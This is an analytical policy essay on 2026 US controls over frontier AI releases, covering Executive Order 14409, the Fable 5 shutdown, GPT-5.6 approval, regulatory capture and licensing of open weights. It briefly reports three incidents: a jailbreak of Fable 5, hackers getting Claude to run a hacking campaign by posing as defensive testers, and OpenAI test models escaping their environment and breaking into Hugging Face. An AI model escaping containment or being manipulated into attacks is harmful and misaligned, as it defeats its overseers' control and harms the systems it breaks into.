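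Trump first delayed an executive order on the subject, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers of these models could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

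The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports.

Ng called the order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise", and thanked Sacks for helping to make it so. In a law firm briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues pointed out that the framework, though voluntary, could still put some pressure on companies to join, because those that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

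Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version with stronger safeguards, released to the public three days earlier. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government did not give details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and objected that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

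Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called the controls "a licensing regime by another name" but doubted the theory that Amazon wanted to undermine Anthropic's models for commercial reasons.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before launch, the first such request to an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners, and Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI complied but wrote that the process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

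The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for Anthropic's models on 30 June, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day with extra restrictions on cybersecurity questions. GPT-5.6 got its "green light" on 8 July. Later that month, a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already written that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

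The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August but kept it secret. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would use it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that it had previewed the framework with a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source firms out of its conversations. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter in August asked for the standards behind restrictions on models, and in September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the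 White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which would bring the people who assess the models closer to the politicians.

### Whom the controls hurt, and whom they could help

Government control of releases burdened the market leaders first. Anthropic lost its best public model for 19 days, and OpenAI waited almost two weeks for permission to launch its own model widely, while their rivals' models stayed on sale. This is some evidence against the claim that such control simply protects the largest companies.

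The episode is weaker evidence about the cost to small firms, because the government did not withdraw a small firm's model. Anthropic could still sell its older models in June, but a start-up with a single product would have had nothing to sell for 19 days. Executive Order 14409 does not exempt start-ups. Its threshold depends on a model's hacking ability, regardless of the developer's size or budget.

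Secrecy makes this worse. In a joint letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The signatories included the free-market R Street Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen, and several of them want more regulation of AI, so the critics' argument had spread well beyond the opponents of regulation. The letter accepted that some parts of the framework might have to stay confidential for national security. But a company that has seen the rules can prepare for them during training, while one that hasn't may discover them only when it is ready to launch. In June, before the framework existed, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody knew the requirements for approval, not even the administration, so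 at that point the large companies had the same problem.

A different danger is that officials could use their discretion to favour or punish particular companies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who holds up one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. The think tank is hostile to Trump, and the record of 2026 does not show that any company won approval this way. There is more reason to suspect punishment. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The digital rights group EFF told a court that the motive was to punish Anthropic for not cooperating.

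Punishing a company is not regulatory capture, however, because here the government was steering the industry. Such control can still lead to capture, because when approval depends on officials' goodwill, companies have a reason to cultivate it, and well-connected ones have an advantage. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz supported Trump in 2024 and described a three-hour dinner at which they discussed AI policy with him. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) concludes that they wanted access all along. Their account of the dinner shows that they had access, but not that they used it to influence the release of any model.

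Ng became more critical after 12 June. He complained that both the government and Anthropic had shown their power to restrict what other people can do with AI. In July, *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in his newsletter, questioned whether governments should intervene in releases at all, since capture could lead to only a few models getting through. It said the process for any intervention should be predictable, fair and transparent, and disclosed that Ng sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic had asked for much the same process on the night it switched Fable off, but it wanted the government to have the power to block a release.

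## Would government approval before release end open-weight models?

Whether an approval requirement would end open-weight models depends on what developers would have to show. Some conditions are easy to meet for a hosted model but impossible to meet for published weights, and a regulator who insisted on them would in effect ban open release.

### Why open weights are harder to approve

Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator can't correct a mistaken approval. The expected harm from approving a model is roughly p × h × T, where p is the chance that the tests miss a dangerous ability, h is the monthly harm if they do, and T is the number of months the model stays useful to attackers. Suppose officials need one month to discover the problem and withdraw a hosted model, while an open model stays useful for two years. T is then 24 times larger for the open model, so p has to be 24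 times smaller to keep the expected harm the same. These numbers are only illustrative, and the benefits of an open model also last for those two years, but the regulator still needs better tests for open weights.

Those tests are also harder to design. A company that hosts its model can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and cut off abusers, but none of these safeguards comes with a downloaded file. The model may still have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals, so a regulator has to test what the model can do without them. A hosted model could pass because of its safeguards while an identical open model failed.

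Approval also applies only to the version the regulator tested. People fine-tune open models, merge them and pass on copies, and nobody keeps a register. If a researcher finds a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The developer also can't promise to report misuse or refuse certain customers, as a licence might require, because it doesn't know who is using the model.

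### Bans, tests and liability

An approval test can let some open models through, depending on the pass mark, whereas a ban on open weights stops every release it covers, however harmless the model. Most open models would probably pass if developers only had to show that a model adds no serious danger to what people can already do, but none would pass if developers had to prove that no modified copy could ever cause harm.

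Liability rules don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, but they can still deter release. A developer who might have to pay for harm that strangers cause with a model may decide not to publish it, especially since free downloads bring in no money to cover the damages. This was the more serious objection to SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for many modified copies of their models.

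The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would come close to banning capable open models if the department demanded safeguards that nobody could remove, but it would be much milder if the department tested only for a few extreme capabilities.

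### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Y Combinator, published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Their economic argument is that start-ups and universities can build on an advanced open-weight model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can also run the model on their own machines, so they don't depend on a single supplier.

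On security, the letter argues that outsiders can examine open models and find their flaws, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. It adds that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. An incident that same month supports this last point. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out that no open weights were involved.

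Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, has made a more political argument since 2023. He says that if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect, restricting it leaves that power with the few companies and officials who still have access. This argument gets stronger as models get more capable, whereas the economic argument works just as well for modest ones. But the argument for caution gets stronger too, because a more capable model is more useful to a terrorist. Howard's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who fear abuse by governments and large companies more than abuse by small groups.

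The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that the government should not prohibit open weights, should avoid "premature restrictions", and should tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter doesn't mention licensing, so a company could sign it and still support testing before release. However, waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for open weights because nobody can undo their release.

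By 27 July there were 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI had joined by then. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270 organisations, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

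OpenAI's signature is a little surprising because, two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The letter acknowledges enough of the risks that OpenAI could hold both positions. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia, which led the effort, sells chips to people who want to run their own models.

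### The case for testing open and closed models alike

Dario Amodei, setting out Anthropic's position on 27 July, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wanted mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

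Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it. Amodei and the letter could both be right about their own examples, which is a reason to test for particular dangers instead of treating openness as simply safe or unsafe.

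The same test may affect open and closed models differently. If hosted safeguards count towards passing, a closed model has an advantage that an open one can't match. Amodei said testing should establish whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training that might make open models safer. He did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, so its proposal could stop individual open releases without banning all open models.

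Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. The White House accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. The Next Web concluded that no other company involved had suffered such direct commercial harm. Amodei answered that banning Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, but "that has never been my goal". Opposing such a ban goes against Anthropic's immediate interest, which makes this part of his statement more credible. His support for mandatory testing goes less against that interest, since Anthropic already tests its models.

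David Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas and was formerly a lawyer for the open-model developer Ai2, argues on legal grounds in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open models should follow the same rules as closed ones on copyright, privacy and safety. He would allow a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. He compares developers who answer safety concerns by releasing more open models to firefighters selling flamethrowers. He also doubts that open models have done much to weaken the large companies' dominance.

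His account of how developers lose control is sound, and the July letter concedes much of it. He gives no measurement to support his claim that misuse becomes "exponentially" more likely. He makes a good case against exempting open developers from ordinary law, but that doesn't establish that they should need permission to publish.

### Evidence of misuse

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency said attacks had become faster and cheaper, largely because hacking software was widely available "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Security teams had originally used such software to test their own defences.

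This is good evidence that criminals use open models, but weaker evidence for licensing them. The resellers offer illicit access to models that run on someone else's servers, so keeping weights secret would not stop that part of the trade. The agency also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. A licence requirement limited to frontier models might not cover the cheap models they used. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected capable open models to make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

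LeCun thinks companies exploit this kind of evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to run a large hacking campaign with little human involvement. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, and LeCun replied, according to The Stack, that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that "open source models are regulated out of existence". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes the exchange.

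One reply is that the report was about Anthropic's own closed model. The hackers tricked Claude by presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm, and it carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A company that wanted to discredit open models would be unlikely to choose this example, although it could still say that it had detected and stopped the attack, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. Amodei's later statement also contradicts the claim that Anthropic wants to outlaw open models, but it doesn't rule out a preference for rules that burden them more. Whether the study was dubious depends on the quality of its evidence, not on Anthropic's motives.

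LeCun, a critic of Anthropic, also objected when the government restricted its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reported that he compared the move to banning the printing press. He accepted safety rules but not "blocking the spread of knowledge".

### Companies that closed their models without a licensing rule

Alibaba's behaviour suggests that licensing is not the main threat to open weights. The company became known for its open Qwen models but has kept the top ones closed, though no licensing rule forced it to.

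Meta has moved in the same direction. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, citing new safety concerns. Meta still signed the letter a year later, which is consistent with his statement because the letter defends the freedom to publish weights without committing anyone to do so. Safety may not be the only reason for Meta's caution, since a company that has spent billions on a model has an obvious reason to charge for it, especially if competitors could otherwise build on it for free.

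These decisions show that open releases can dwindle without licensing, but licensing could also stop the companies that still want to publish. Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly even though the model approached the performance of the best American models. A licence requirement would matter most to developers like Moonshot, whose strategy depends on giving models away.

### What could an American rule do about foreign models?

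Axios noted in July that Chinese developers dominate open-weight models. Amodei wrote that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. If the most capable open models are already foreign, a rule that stops American companies from publishing weights does little to limit what attackers can use. It would achieve more if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of the Chinese ones. Even then, it would delay attackers by only a few months unless other countries adopted similar rules.

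The government could instead restrict the use of Chinese models, and in July some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over the alleged distillation of Fable. Ofonagoro reports in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* that nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to impose a ban, warning that it would raise costs and reduce competition.

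A ban on business use could be enforced against companies but would do little to stop criminals, who can download the same files from abroad. Amodei made this point, and added that the Chinese models he feared most might be ones trained in secret for the army and the security services. He preferred to limit China's access to advanced chips and to act against large-scale distillation. Both measures slow the training of new models, while a ban on use comes after the weights are in circulation. He also thought that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because that is in its interest too.

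There is a reasonable security argument for keeping Chinese models out of some systems, such as military ones. But a general ban would hurt the start-ups that critics of licensing want to protect and help the American companies that sell closed models.

### Rules that leave room for open release

Regulators could base approval on capability, testing whether a model adds to the danger from those already available. An open model that only matches Kimi K3 gives attackers little they can't download today. This approach would spare most open developers. But if each release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could lead to a very dangerous model without any of them failing the test.

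Another possibility is staged release, in which a developer would first offer the model to selected testers, then as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. This lowers the chance of a mistaken approval, the p in the calculation above, because many more people will have tried to misuse the model before the decision becomes final. But it also delays publication. If competitors abroad are only a few months behind, a long trial could make an American open model out of date by the time anyone can download it.

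A right to challenge licensing decisions in court would limit officials' discretion, and the US Constitution may require such a right. Andreessen's claim that banning the publication of code violates free speech has some precedent. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that a licence requirement for exporting encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

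Model weights are a harder case than source code, because programmers can learn from reading code but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The government could make the same argument about weights that help someone make a biological weapon. It would have a harder time defending a licence for all large models, or one that let officials delay a release indefinitely, since the Supreme Court has required prompt court review where the government licenses speech.

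### The two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 show how differently Congress could treat open weights without requiring developers to get a licence. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers of frontier models to publish information about their risks. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to be able to shut their models down.

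| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for the largest | Companies that host a model costing over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Publishing weights | Counts as deployment | Probably not covered by itself |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | The Homeland Security Secretary, after a serious incident |

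The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The definitions contain no exception for open weights, and they list "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. A substantial modification requires a new report when it calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The government would license the outside organisations that assess the largest developers, but not the developers themselves. These organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an open model could pass that test.

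The bill would give the Commerce Secretary a form of pre-deployment veto, the power to suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency. A suspension order could block the release of a model's weights, but it would do much less after they were published. It would apply to modified versions of the model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded a copy and worked alone.

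The bill is less clear about models that only match what is already available. It counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available", which might excuse an American model no better than a downloadable Chinese one. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information comes from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not rely on it by pointing to Kimi K3.

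Developers could challenge a final order in court. A provisional order could last up to 45 days before the final one, and during that time courts could intervene only over claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The delay would mean lost sales for a hosted model, and could also raise the question of prior restraint for a publisher of weights. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

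The AI Kill Switch Act targets hosted services. A company that only posts weights for download would probably be exempt, while a cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model would have to be able to shut down its own copies. The bill thus avoids the duty in early versions of SB 1047 that critics considered impossible to meet. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) quoted the bill's co-author, who linked its urgency to "advanced closed-weight models" that were already hacking other companies.

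The exemption is not secure, however, because the Homeland Security Secretary would have to update the bill's definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available. A future Secretary could use that power to spare open models, or to try to extend the shutdown duty to companies that publish weights. If the duty covered copies held by other people, it would effectively ban publishing weights, because the companies can't shut those copies down.
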